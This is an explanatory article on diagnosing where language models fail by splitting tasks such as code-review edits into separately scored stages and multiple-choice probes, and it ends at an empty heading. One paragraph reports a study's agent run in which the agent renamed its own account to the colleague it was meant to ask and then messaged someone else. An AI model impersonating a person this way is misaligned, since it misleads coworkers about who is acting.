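# Splitting a multi-step task into multiple-choice probes to find where a language model fails

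## What does it mean to split a task into separately tested stages?

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which together stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning or programming skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used this definition to review 445 benchmarks. Many of these abilities are compound. For example, a programmer has to find a bug before fixing it, and a benchmark that scores only the fix cannot distinguish a model that never found the bug from one that found it but repaired it badly. Some benchmark designers therefore divide the task into stages, each with an intermediate result they can check, and test each stage separately. *Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring the components of a compound ability separately, as does *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside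 evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

Code review supplies a small example. Before a software team accepts a change to its code, a colleague reads the change and leaves comments, and the author revises. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReviewQA*, built a benchmark from 900 such comments on open-source projects. One of them concerns this line of Python:

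`PYTHON_VERSIONS = [f"3.{v}" for v in range(7, 11)]`

The line computes a list of four version numbers, 3.7 to 3.10. The reviewer would "prefer to write these out as literals", meaning as values typed directly into the code, unless the project can pull them from a configuration file that updates itself. The comment ends with a suggestion to test against version 3.11 as well. The developer's revision reads:

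`PYTHON_VERSIONS = ["3.7", "3.8", "3.9", "3.10", "3.11"]`

A model receives the comment and the few lines of code around the list, and must return the revised lines. The benchmark compares the model's output with the developer's version, called the gold answer.

### What an end-to-end test records

The end-to-end score is the share of tasks whose final output is correct, whatever happened on the way. The benchmark's designer has to decide what counts as correct, and for edits like this one the usual rule is exact match: the output must be identical to the reference. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, write the rule for N code revisions as

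$$\text{EXM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{EXM}_i, \qquad \text{EXM}_i = 1 \text{ if } \tilde{c}_i = \hat{c}_i \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\tilde{c}_i$ is the model's revision and $\hat{c}_i$ the human one. Exact match is cheap, and it leaves no room for a grader's opinion. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used it for at least part of their scoring.

Exact-match scoring is also very strict. A model would fail if it put the five versions in single quotation marks, which Python treats the same as double ones, or if it took the reviewer's other suggestion and read the versions from the configuration file. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) reports this problem in a system that edits Stack Overflow code in response to comments. The system's exact-match score was 9.3%, but many of the edits that didn't match had correctly made the requested change in a different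 layout.

Test-based scoring avoids the problem of layout by running the code. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem comes with two sets of tests, which the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch changes that break something else. A model solves the problem only if its code passes both sets. But tests can also be too narrow. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and in 35.5% of them the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In one, the tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned.

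Review comments are hard to turn into tests because reviewers often care how code reads as well as what it does. Suppose a model changed only `range(7, 11)` to `range(7, 12)` in the old line. The program would compute the same five versions as the developer's list and pass a test of its behaviour, even though the reviewer had asked for literals. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human review comments into tests and addresses this problem by using more than one kind of test. One runs a function on malformed input and checks that it returns `False`. Another looks for the word `TextField` in the source code, because the reviewer had asked for that type of field.

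Under either rule, each task yields only a pass or a fail. Lin and colleagues tested 72 open models in 2025, and the best one matched the developer's revision in 50.3% of cases, so it failed on nearly 450 comments. In the Python example, exact match gives a failing model zero whether it deleted the list, changed an import line near it, or wrote out the literals but left out 3.11.

The request contains at least three questions: what kind of change does the reviewer want, where should it go, and what should the new code be? The later answers depend on the earlier ones, so a mistake about the kind of change or its location can lead to a mistake in the code. Evaluators call this error propagation. Lin and colleagues turn each question into a probe, a separate question that tests one stage. Their probes are multiple-choice, with one correct answer (the gold answer) and several wrong ones (distractors).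 The probes for the Python example are as follows.

| Stage | What the model must pick | Gold answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change type | The kind of change the comment requests | Modify the code | Only add lines; only delete lines |
| Localisation | The line to modify | Line 4 | Lines 1, 2 and 6 |
| Solution | The revision the comment requests | The new list, assigned with `=` | The new list with `>=`, `<=` or `!=` in place of `=` |

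The word "probe" has an older, different use in research on language models, where it usually means a probing classifier, a small program that researchers train to predict some property of a text, such as its grammar, from the numbers inside the model as it processes that text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) surveys this method, which gives evidence about what information the model's internal activations contain. The probes in a benchmark like CodeReviewQA are instead questions, and they give evidence about which answers the model picks.

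### Three ways of testing stages

Suppose a model, given the reviewer's comment, writes the versions out as literals but stops at 3.10. The end-to-end test records a failure. Evaluators can find out more in three ways, which would produce quite different records of this failure.

**Isolated probes.** The evaluator asks a separate question about each stage, without running the full task, and supplies any earlier results the question needs. Lin and colleagues' localisation question gives the correct change type, and their solution question gives both the change type and the correct lines. A wrong answer about the change type therefore cannot affect the answer about location. The forgetful model would presumably pick "modify" and line 4. It might well pick the right solution too, because the options already contain 3.11 and differ only in the sign before the list. It would then pass all three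 probes despite failing the edit. Isolated probes measure whether a model can handle a stage when given the correct earlier results. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests as a baseline on mathematics and date problems, and warns that they may overstate performance on the whole task.

With **gold help**, the model still attempts the full task, but the evaluator gives it correct intermediate answers and checks whether the final output changes. An and colleagues illustrate this with a school problem about Janet, who sells eggs. The model has to add up the eggs she uses each day, subtract them from the eggs she has, and multiply the remainder by the price. The model fails the problem as written, and fails again when they supply the sum. When they also supply the number of eggs left for sale, it correctly answers $18. They conclude that the model could multiply but could not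 subtract and multiply in combination, which is a narrower finding than "cannot subtract". For the Python edit, the evaluator would ask for the full revision again, first telling the model that the comment calls for a modification, then also that it concerns line 4. The forgetful model already had both of these right, so it would probably forget 3.11 again, and the failure would have to be in working out the new code. The evaluator can't supply the gold answer to the last stage, because that answer is the edit itself. An and colleagues withhold the last step for the same reason.

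Gold help is easy to combine with other tests. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on each step of a mathematics problem alone, then on the whole problem with no help, with a plan of the steps, and with both the plan and the answers to its steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about images and video, and supplies wrong intermediate answers as well as correct ones to measure how much the final result depends on each.

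**Stage labels.** The evaluator can also leave the attempt unchanged and have a person, another model or a fixed rule judge afterwards where it went wrong. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule to coding agents, systems in which a model opens files and edits code over many turns. The rule compares the files an agent opened and the functions it read and changed with those that the developers' own fix touched. A failed attempt is labelled "search" if the agent opened fewer than half of the relevant files, and "edit quality" if it changed the right functions but the code still failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a judge model on cases where a model should have obeyed one instruction over a conflicting one. The judge reads the reasoning and final response of each failed attempt and decides whether the model missed the instruction, resolved the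 conflict wrongly, or resolved it correctly but then gave a response that didn't match.

For the Python edit, the label might be "right line, wrong code". That is more informative than three passes on isolated probes, and it describes the failure that occurred. The judge still has to decide whether forgetting 3.11 was a slip in writing the code or a failure to take in the last sentence of the comment. It could be either, and the edit looks the same in both cases.

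### The designer's stages and the model's own steps

In all three methods, the designer, or a model working for the designer, decides what the stages are. Lin and colleagues argue that a model must recognise the type of change, find the lines and settle on a solution before it can write the revision. This is a sensible account of what the task involves, but it doesn't show that a given model goes through those steps.

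The localisation probe requires the model to name a line number, but the full task doesn't. A model that returns the revised code can copy the lines above the list, write the new list, and copy the rest, which changes line 4 without working out that it is the fourth line. The model might also remember the project's later code from training. This is plausible for public code, since OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the developers' fix, or details of the problem description, word for word on some SWE-bench tasks.

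There is some direct evidence that a model can produce the right edit and still answer the probes incorrectly. Lin and colleagues looked at the edits that five of their models got exactly right, and found that the models missed at least one probe on 49.0% to 99.6% of them, depending on the model. They take this as a sign of memorisation, and it may be in part, but some of the misses could also come from inconsistency with the format. Their scoring counts a question as correct only if the model picks the right option under every ordering of the options, which means all 24 orderings when there are four options. In either case, the models produced the edit despite missing a probe, so it is risky to treat a missed probe as the cause when an edit fails. The claim that a particular stage caused a particular failure is called a stage attribution, and a wrong answer to the matching question is not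 enough to support it.

An and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect the steps that produced its answer. Hu and colleagues raise the same doubt about isolated sub-questions, since a model may answer them one way and rely on something else in the full task. They therefore set the intermediate answers themselves and measure the effect on the final one. This intervention shows what the final answer depends on when the prompt includes a stage's answer, but it does not show that the model computes that stage's answer on its own.

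Kim and colleagues found 350 SWE-bench problems that at least two models had solved, and in 93.7% of them the solutions changed exactly the same functions. This is decent support for using the developers' fix to judge where an edit should be made, though the sample leans towards easier problems, and two agents can reach the same function by different routes. Kim and colleagues count an action as relevant if it touches code that the developers' fix touches, but they don't treat the fix as the truth about what an agent should do.

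Researchers also divide similar tasks into different stages. Lin and colleagues divide a code edit into type, location and solution, while Kim and colleagues divide it into searching, reading and editing, with no stage for the type of change. The number of stages affects the results too. Wang and colleagues count a model as passing their test of separate steps only if it solves every step, so splitting the same problem into more steps makes the test stricter.

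## Why does an end-to-end score not show which stage failed?

A little probability theory shows how much the end-to-end score for a code edit hides. Let $S_1$ be the event that the model gets the change type right, $S_2$ that it finds the right lines, and $S_3$ that it works out the right new code. The probability that all three happen is

$$P(S_1, S_2, S_3) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2),$$

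where the bar means "given that". For example, $P(S_2 \mid S_1)$ is the model's success rate at finding the lines, counting only the tasks where it got the change type right. This is the chain rule, and it holds for any three events.

Predicting an end-to-end score from the chain rule requires assuming that the final output is correct exactly when every stage is correct. Evaluators often also assume that the stages are independent, so that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next. The predicted score is then the product $p_1 p_2 p_3$, or $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ for $N$ steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states both assumptions in deriving this formula. Under them, a model that gets 99% of steps right would fail more often than it succeeds on tasks with 69 or more steps.

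Both assumptions are often wrong, but even when they hold exactly, the score doesn't identify the weak stage. Suppose Model A succeeds at the three stages with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.62, and Model B with probabilities 0.62, 0.9 and 0.9. Both get about 50% of edits right. Model A usually understands the comment but often writes the wrong code, while Model B misjudges the kind of change on 38% of comments and does well after that. Their developers would need to fix different things. A model with a success rate of 0.795 at every stage would also get the same score. Testing on more comments would measure the 50% more precisely, but a single score can't determine three unknown success rates.

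### Early failures hide later ones

Knowing where the first error occurred in each failed attempt would help. The table shows this for Models A and B, and for a third model before and after a repair to its first stage, all under the simple product.

| Model | Success rate at each stage | First error in change type | First error in localisation | First error in solution | Correct edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
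| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.62 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 30.8% | 50.2% |
| B | 0.62, 0.9, 0.9 | 38.0% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 50.2% |
| C | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| C, change type repaired | 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

First errors easily distinguish Model A from Model B, but they are less helpful with Model C, which is equally bad at recognising the change type and working out the code. Its first error is in the change type in 50% of tasks and in the code in only 22.5%, because half of the attempts have already failed at the change type. If the evaluator repairs the first stage, for example by telling the model the correct change type, the first error is in the code in 45% of tasks. This is twice as many as before, although the model is no worse at writing code.

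Counts of first errors therefore don't reliably show which stage to fix. For Model C, perfecting either the change type or the solution would raise the end-to-end score to 45%, even though the change type accounts for more than twice as many first errors.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose half of the comments are easy, with a 95% success rate at each stage, and half are hard, with a 45% success rate. The model's average success rate at each stage is then 70%, and multiplying those averages predicts that it will get 34% of edits right. It would get 47% right, because its successes at each stage fall mostly on the same easy comments.

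Clustering matters when you multiply the scores from isolated probes. A localisation probe supplies the correct change type on every comment, including the hard ones, so in this example it would measure a success rate of 70%. The chain rule uses the success rate on comments where the model got the change type right by itself, which is 79%. If Model C's first stage were repaired, the comments that newly get past it would probably be harder than average, so the model's solution failures could more than double.

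### Wrong steps, right answer

A model can also get a stage wrong and still reach the correct answer, which is called recovery. In the Python example, the comment mentions version 3.11, so a model might get the change type wrong by deciding that the reviewer only wants something added. It might then replace the old line with exactly the list that the developer wrote.

Psychologists dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In 1980 Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, introduced a multicomponent latent trait model for ability tests. A latent trait is an ability that researchers infer from test answers because they can't observe it directly. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, describe the model, in which the probability that person $s$ solves the whole of item $i$ is

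$$P(X_{isT}=1) = \prod_k P(X_{isk}=1) = \prod_k \frac{e^{\theta_{sk}-\beta_{ik}}}{1+e^{\theta_{sk}-\beta_{ik}}}.$$

Here $\theta_{sk}$ is the person's ability on component $k$ and $\beta_{ik}$ is the difficulty of that component in the item. Each factor is the chance of success on one component "given the correct outcome of the preceding component", as in the chain rule. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and one whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. Because the model multiplies these chances, strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 50% chance on the first component will solve at most half of such items, however good they are at the rest. Embretson and Yang contrast this with models that add a person's abilities together, which let one ability compensate for another.

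Whitely tested the model on verbal analogies such as "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" People first answered the complete items and later did two subtasks made from the same items. In the image construction task, they saw the analogy without answer options and had to state the rule behind it, for example that a glove covers a hand. In the response evaluation task, they received a correct rule and had to choose the right option. Response evaluation is effectively an isolated probe, much like the solution question that Lin and colleagues wrote for code review.

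Since Whitely had results for the subtasks and for the complete items, the model could include two further numbers to link them. One, $a$, is the probability of solving the item when the person passes every component. The other, $g$, is the probability of solving it after failing at least one. If $q$ is the probability of passing every component, then

$$P(\text{solved}) = a\,q + g\,(1-q).$$

The simple product is the case where $a = 1$ and $g = 0$. If $a$ is below 1, people sometimes fail an item despite passing all of its parts, as do language models. If $g$ is above 0, the cause may be recovery, lucky guesses or badly designed subtasks. All the correct edits that Lin and colleagues' models made despite missing a probe would count towards $g$, whatever the reason for the miss.

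Recovery makes an end-to-end score even harder to interpret. With $a = 1$, a model could score 60% by getting every stage right on 60% of tasks and never recovering, or by getting every stage right on 50% of tasks and recovering on a fifth of the others. Recovery also reduces how much a repair raises the score. If Model C recovered on a fifth of its faulty attempts, both before and after the repair, repairing the change type would raise its score by 18 points instead of 22.5.

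Researchers can sometimes estimate the components from whole-item scores alone, but only if they already know a good deal about the items. *A General Latent Trait Model for Response Processes* (Embretson, 1984) extended the model by relating the difficulty of each component to features of the item. Embretson later used this approach on a test of abstract reasoning puzzles. Earlier studies had found that the number and level of the rules in a puzzle strongly predicted its difficulty, so Embretson could estimate working memory separately from more general control of attention and strategy. Something similar might work for code review. If a benchmark had two sets of comments that differed only in how hard it was to find the relevant lines, the difference between a model's scores on the two sets would give information about localisation that a single average over 900 mixed comments does not.

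### How much a model recovers after an early fault

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, measured how well a pipeline recovers from a planted mistake. They used 120 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with awkwardly large numbers, and divided the work into four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. A separate call to the same model handled each stage, and each stage after the first saw only the message from the stage before it. On every problem, they planted a bogus step and a wrong answer in the first stage's message. They report retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by the same pipeline's accuracy without it.

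Retention was between 0.23 and 0.67 for the four models. It would be zero if every stage had to be right. Bu and colleagues repeated the test with the original problem visible to one, two or all three of the later stages. The table shows the two extremes.

| Model | Accuracy without fault, problem hidden | Retention, problem hidden | Accuracy without fault, problem visible | Retention, problem visible |
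|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 0.957 |

Bu and colleagues explain the difference by re-derivability, which is how much of the information a stage needs can be rebuilt from the original problem. In terms of Whitely's model, accuracy after the planted fault estimates $g$ for that fault. This accuracy was 13% to 21% when the later stages couldn't see the problem, and 37% to 60% when they all could. Most of the improvement came from showing the problem to the stage that received the faulty message. For Qwen3-14B, this change alone raised retention from 0.368 to 0.762.

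Longer prompts do not explain the gain. When Bu and colleagues showed the later stages a version of the problem with every word blanked out, Qwen3-14B's retention was only 0.221, and it rose as they restored the words. Passing along the messages from all the earlier stages as well as the problem made no detectable difference for three of the models and lowered Llama's accuracy, which makes sense because the messages contain the fault.

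Llama's high retention is weak evidence that it can cope with a fault. The model solved only 20% of the problems when there was no fault, so its score had little room to fall, and the uncertainty interval for its retention runs from 0.41 to 1. The evidence about how much a fault hurts performance therefore comes from the other three models. For Qwen3-14B, seeing the problem helped about as much without the fault as with it, so the gain may have little to do with recovering from the fault. The experiment also covers only one kind of fault, planted in one place, in fairly small models with their extended reasoning switched off. On tasks with yes-or-no answers, the same kind of fault did much less damage.

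An ordinary attempt at a code edit is closer to the version where every later stage can see the problem, since the model has the reviewer's comment throughout. A wrong judgement about the change type may therefore do little harm, but models do not always use the information they have. Even when every later stage could see the problem, Phi-4 scored 21 points higher with an uninformative line in place of the faulty message, so the wrong answer was still misleading it.

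In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read and annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and they found the same thing. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An end-to-end test would record only that the agent never copied the code. In the typical run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. These figures don't show how often agents recover, because a run that recovered fully would not be among the failures.

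Errors can also become harder to spot as they pass from stage to stage. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in financial reports that four agents wrote in sequence. GPT-4o, checking without access to the source documents, flagged 72.0% of them after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, later agents might have turned a wrong cost figure into a growth rate and explained it with a sentence about supply chains.

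Singh and Pawar also applied a product model to errors. They put an automatic check after each of the first three stages and multiplied the rates at which wrong numbers escaped each check. The model predicted that 10.6% of wrong numbers would survive to the end, but 16.2% did. They attribute the gap to rounding and changes in number format. Dependence between the checks probably matters too. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the wrong numbers and all three together caught 76.9%, whereas independent checks with the same individual rates would have caught 89%.

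### The product model on longer tasks

The gap between the product of the subtask pass rates and the real score can be much larger when a task has many steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of requests to other software, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a meter reading. The models passed 93% of the individual subtasks. They also passed 74% of the chains of 20 subtasks, excluding chains that no model had solved. Multiplying the subtask pass rates gives a prediction 33 points lower.

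This is strong evidence against using the product as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the models recovered from many errors. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on, and Wan and colleagues deliberately kept such dependencies sparse, so a model could often skip a subtask or get it wrong and still pass. Successful runs on the longest chains typically made 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. In 77% of the failed runs on these chains, the model had done the work correctly and made a mistake only in the answer it returned. Neither the 74% nor the product of the subtask rates shows this.

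Errors can also make further errors more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. After a review of failed attempts at three kinds of agent task, the paper judges that something like it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). It warns that deciding which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. If self-conditioning is common, a model's average accuracy per step will understate its accuracy on steps where nothing has gone wrong yet. The chain rule needs the accuracy on those steps, so multiplying average accuracies would give too pessimistic an estimate for long tasks.

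The cleanest measurements of how accuracy changes with length come from arithmetic. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by giving them two numbers and a written procedure, with steps such as "divide $S_4$ by $S_2$ to get $S_5$". The models didn't have to plan, and each step was a single operation. Averaged over 55,000 examples, accuracy was 63% for 5-step procedures and 20% for 95-step procedures. It fell by a further 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one.

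These averages don't fit the simple product. An accuracy of 63% over five steps corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate a model would get fewer than one in 6,000 of the longest procedures, with 95 steps, right. The models got one in five right. Much of the difference must come from averaging over very different models and operations, since accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Most of the successes at 95 steps presumably come from strong models doing easy operations, just as successes clustered on easy comments in the earlier example. Some mistakes may also be harmless, because when steps use values from several steps back, a few intermediate values never affect the final one.

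The models rarely corrected themselves after giving a wrong answer. When Panda and colleagues counted an example as correct if any of a model's answers was right, instead of checking only the first, average accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This doesn't rule out corrections made before the first answer.

Bad arithmetic does not explain all of the fall in accuracy. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer in the required format fell by about 25 percentage points, and models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. For one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Panda and colleagues counted steps by searching the text for phrases like "Step 12", so they missed any step that a model carried out without writing it down. One of the larger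 models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, often gave its answer almost immediately and showed no steps.

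## How is a request for a code edit turned into multiple-choice probes?

Software engineering researchers call the full editing task automated code refinement, and they call the snippet of code that the reviewer commented on a hunk. In the notation of Lin and colleagues, the task is to estimate

$$P(H_{post} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}),$$

where $H_{pre}$ is the hunk before the review, $R_{nl}$ is the comment (a review in natural language) and $H_{post}$ is the revised hunk. Each of the three probes corresponds to a narrower probability.

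| Probe | What the model must pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Change type recognition | Whether to only add lines, only delete lines, or modify the code | $P(C_{type} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl})$ |
| Change localisation | The exact set of lines to change | $P(C_{loc} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}, C_{type})$ |
| Solution identification | The revision that the comment requests | $P(H_{post} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}, C_{type}, C_{loc})$ |

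Here "modify" covers both removing existing code and adding new code. If the comment calls only for an addition, the correct lines to pick are those just above the new code.

In theory, this is a very neat way to divide the task. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which lines changed and how, so an edit determines its own type and location. By the chain rule, the three probabilities for any single comment therefore multiply to the probability of the whole edit:

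$$P(H_{post} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}) = P(C_{type} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl})\; P(C_{loc} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}, C_{type})\; P(H_{post} \mid H_{pre}, R_{nl}, C_{type}, C_{loc}).$$

If the comment requires only a deletion, the last factor is 1, because correctly identifying the lines to delete fully determines the edit. Lin and colleagues therefore skip the solution question for deletions.

The equation holds for the edits a model writes, but not for its probe scores. Picking one of four revisions is much easier than writing one, and a model's answers to separate questions may not match its edits.

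### Why the later questions contain earlier answers

Supplying the correct change type prevents error propagation, and the localisation question also wouldn't make sense without it. In the Python example from earlier, "line 4" means "replace line 4" if the change is a modification, but "insert something below line 4" if it is an addition. The question in the prompt is therefore which lines the reviewer wants to modify, to delete, or to add code under, depending on the change type.

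The solution prompt has no such wording. Each option is a diff, which lists the removed and added lines with their line numbers. All four options change the same lines and differ in only one detail, so they reveal the change type and the location.

The probes in this design can't show how one ability affects another, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate these causal relationships. A model that misjudges the change type might then pick the wrong lines or still pick the right ones, and its score on the localisation probe would be the same either way.

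### How Lin and colleagues made the wrong options

The change type question always has the same three options. The other two questions need new distractors for every comment, and Lin and colleagues made an easy set and a hard set of three for each. They illustrate the difference with a Python script that collects a list of folder paths. The reviewer remarked that it "would be nice if the path was just naturally serializable", meaning that the program could save it to a file without converting it first. The developer made these changes:

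| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `module_dir_paths = sort_and_dedup_paths([` | `module_dir_paths = sorted(set(` |
| 6 | `iree_artifacts.get_module_dir_path(...)` | `str(iree_artifacts.get_module_dir_path(...))` |
| 7 | `for config in run_configs` | No change |
| 8 | `])` | `))` |

The new code turns each path into plain text with `str` and replaces a custom function with Python's own tools for sorting and removing duplicates. The comment mentions neither sorting nor duplicates. The probes for this comment are as follows.

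| Probe | Gold answer | Easy distractors | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change type | Modify the code | Only add lines; only delete lines | The same |
| Localisation | Lines 5, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3; 4, 7, 9; 9, 10, 11 | 1, 5, 6; 3, 5, 6; 3, 5, 8 |
| Solution | The new code, with `iree_artifacts` in line 6 | `struct_lucule`, `assertTrue_localhost` or `indexChat_retry` in its place | `View_DEF`, `develop_weight` or `register_access` in its place |

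All the options in the localisation question have three lines, so their size doesn't give away the answer. Lin and colleagues control the difficulty with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of lines that two sets share divided by the number of different lines in the two sets combined:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The correct set {5, 6, 8} and the hard distractor {1, 5, 6} share two of their four distinct lines, so their similarity is 0.5. The correct set shares no lines with any of the easy distractors. A model that can only roughly locate the change can still answer the easy question, but it has to get every line right to answer the hard one.

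This method can't make a question harder when the edit changes only one line, because two different single lines always have a Jaccard similarity of zero. The median modification in the benchmark changes one line, and the published quartiles imply that at least about 400 of the 900 comments lead to one-line edits. The easy and hard questions for these comments differ only by chance, so the difference between a model's easy and hard localisation scores must come from the longer edits.

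The solution distractors took more work. Lin and colleagues used a second language model, Codestral-22B, to make them in four steps:

1. Split the changed lines of the developer's revision into their smallest grammatical elements, such as names and operators.
2. Measure how surprising each element is to Codestral, given the old code, the comment and the new code so far. The surprisal of a token (a word or part of a word) is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. The score for an element is the average over its tokens.
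3. Hide the element with the highest average and have Codestral fill the gap until it has produced six different wrong versions.
4. Compare each version with the correct revision by cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in the model's numerical representation of them. The three least similar versions become the easy distractors, and the three most similar become the hard ones.

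They then checked by hand that no distractor did the same thing as the correct revision, since a replacement could by chance produce a second correct answer.

The distractors in the published examples don't look much like mistakes a model might plausibly make, although that was the aim. Lin and colleagues ran Codestral at a temperature of 3.5, a very high setting for randomness, to get varied replacements. In the example about paths, even the hard distractors are names that appear nowhere in the code, while the correct option, `iree_artifacts`, is in the old version of the same line, so a model could find it by picking the only familiar name. In the example about Python versions, the distractors contain operators such as `>=`, which would compare the list with something instead of storing it, so anyone who knows Python could reject them without reading the comment.

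The underlying problem is that the element that is hardest for Codestral to predict may have nothing to do with the reviewer's request. In an example that Lin and colleagues kept out of the benchmark to use in prompts, the reviewer asks the developer to rename something to "MediaDetails". All four options contain the new name and differ only in whether a nearby function is called `putExtra`, `postExtra`, `getExtra` or `renameExtra`.

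Sometimes the method does pick a relevant element. In another of these examples, a list of Portuguese words is named `FutureTerms`, and the reviewer points out that the words don't refer to the future and asks for a better name. The options include `ThisTerms`, `NotTerms` and `betterTerms`. The words are forms of "this" and "that", so `ThisTerms` is presumably correct, and picking it takes some understanding of the comment.

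A handful of examples can't show how common each kind of question is. But a designer could get more relevant distractors by starting from the reviewer's comment instead of from surprisal. For the Python versions, one distractor might leave out 3.11, and another might extend the range to 3.11 without writing out the values. A model that had misread the comment might well pick one of these.

### Where the comments came from

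Lin and colleagues took most of their comments from a dataset that Guo and colleagues published in 2024, using the part that covers the nine most popular programming languages on GitHub. This gave them 9,367 comments written since the start of 2022, from 259 popular projects. For each language, they sampled across projects until they had 100 usable comments, adding comments from 2021 for C, JavaScript and Ruby, which fell short. The finished benchmark has 900 comments from 199 projects.

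They rejected some comments as noise because nobody could tell what the reviewer wanted, the reviewer wasn't asking for a change, the developer had ignored the comment, or the dataset had paired it with the wrong code. They rejected others that were real requests but made poor test questions, such as comments that already contained the finished code, were about formatting that an ordinary tool could fix, or couldn't be understood without seeing more of the project.

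Simple filters first removed some comments, such as those shorter than ten characters or containing the word "ditto". Two of the researchers then each judged about 3,000 comments independently over 46 rounds, and settled their disagreements together. Their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high for such a subjective judgement, but both judges were also designing the benchmark and would have shared an idea of what they wanted.

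They kept only 13% of the comments. The low rate is a good reason to check comments by hand, since a benchmark built automatically from the same source would penalise models for failing impossible tasks. It also means the results apply to a fairly narrow kind of comment. The average comment in the benchmark is 18 words long, the median edit changes 25 characters, and the information needed to make the edit is supposed to be in the hunk.

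The benchmark has 721 modifications, 144 deletions and only 35 additions, so a program that always answered "modify" would score 80.1% on the change type probe. The solution probe covers the 756 comments that aren't deletions. The benchmark is also too small for fine comparisons within a single language or change type. If a model gets half of the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points on all 900 comments, 10 points on a single language and 17 points on the additions.

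### Whether new questions prevent memorisation

Lin and colleagues' second reason for using multiple-choice questions was that the unfamiliar format and newly written wrong answers should make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the developer's revision from training.

To test this, they measured how well two models could predict the benchmark's text in each format. Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted 40.3% of the sampled five-token sequences in the original format and 25.1% in the multiple-choice format. The results for Qwen2.5-72B were similar. They concluded that the multiple-choice format reduces the effects of memorisation.

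The evidence for this is weak, because the multiple-choice text includes the distractors. A model is unlikely to predict a name like `struct_lucule` even if it has memorised the project, so the new format would lower these scores even if memorisation mattered just as much as before. In the solution probe, the correct option is the developer's own code, word for word, so a model that remembers the code could recognise it. Memorisation seems less useful for the other two probes, since a project's files don't contain statements like "modify lines 5, 6 and 8". Lin and colleagues accept that a model could still benefit from remembering what the comments and edits mean.

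### Where to divide a task

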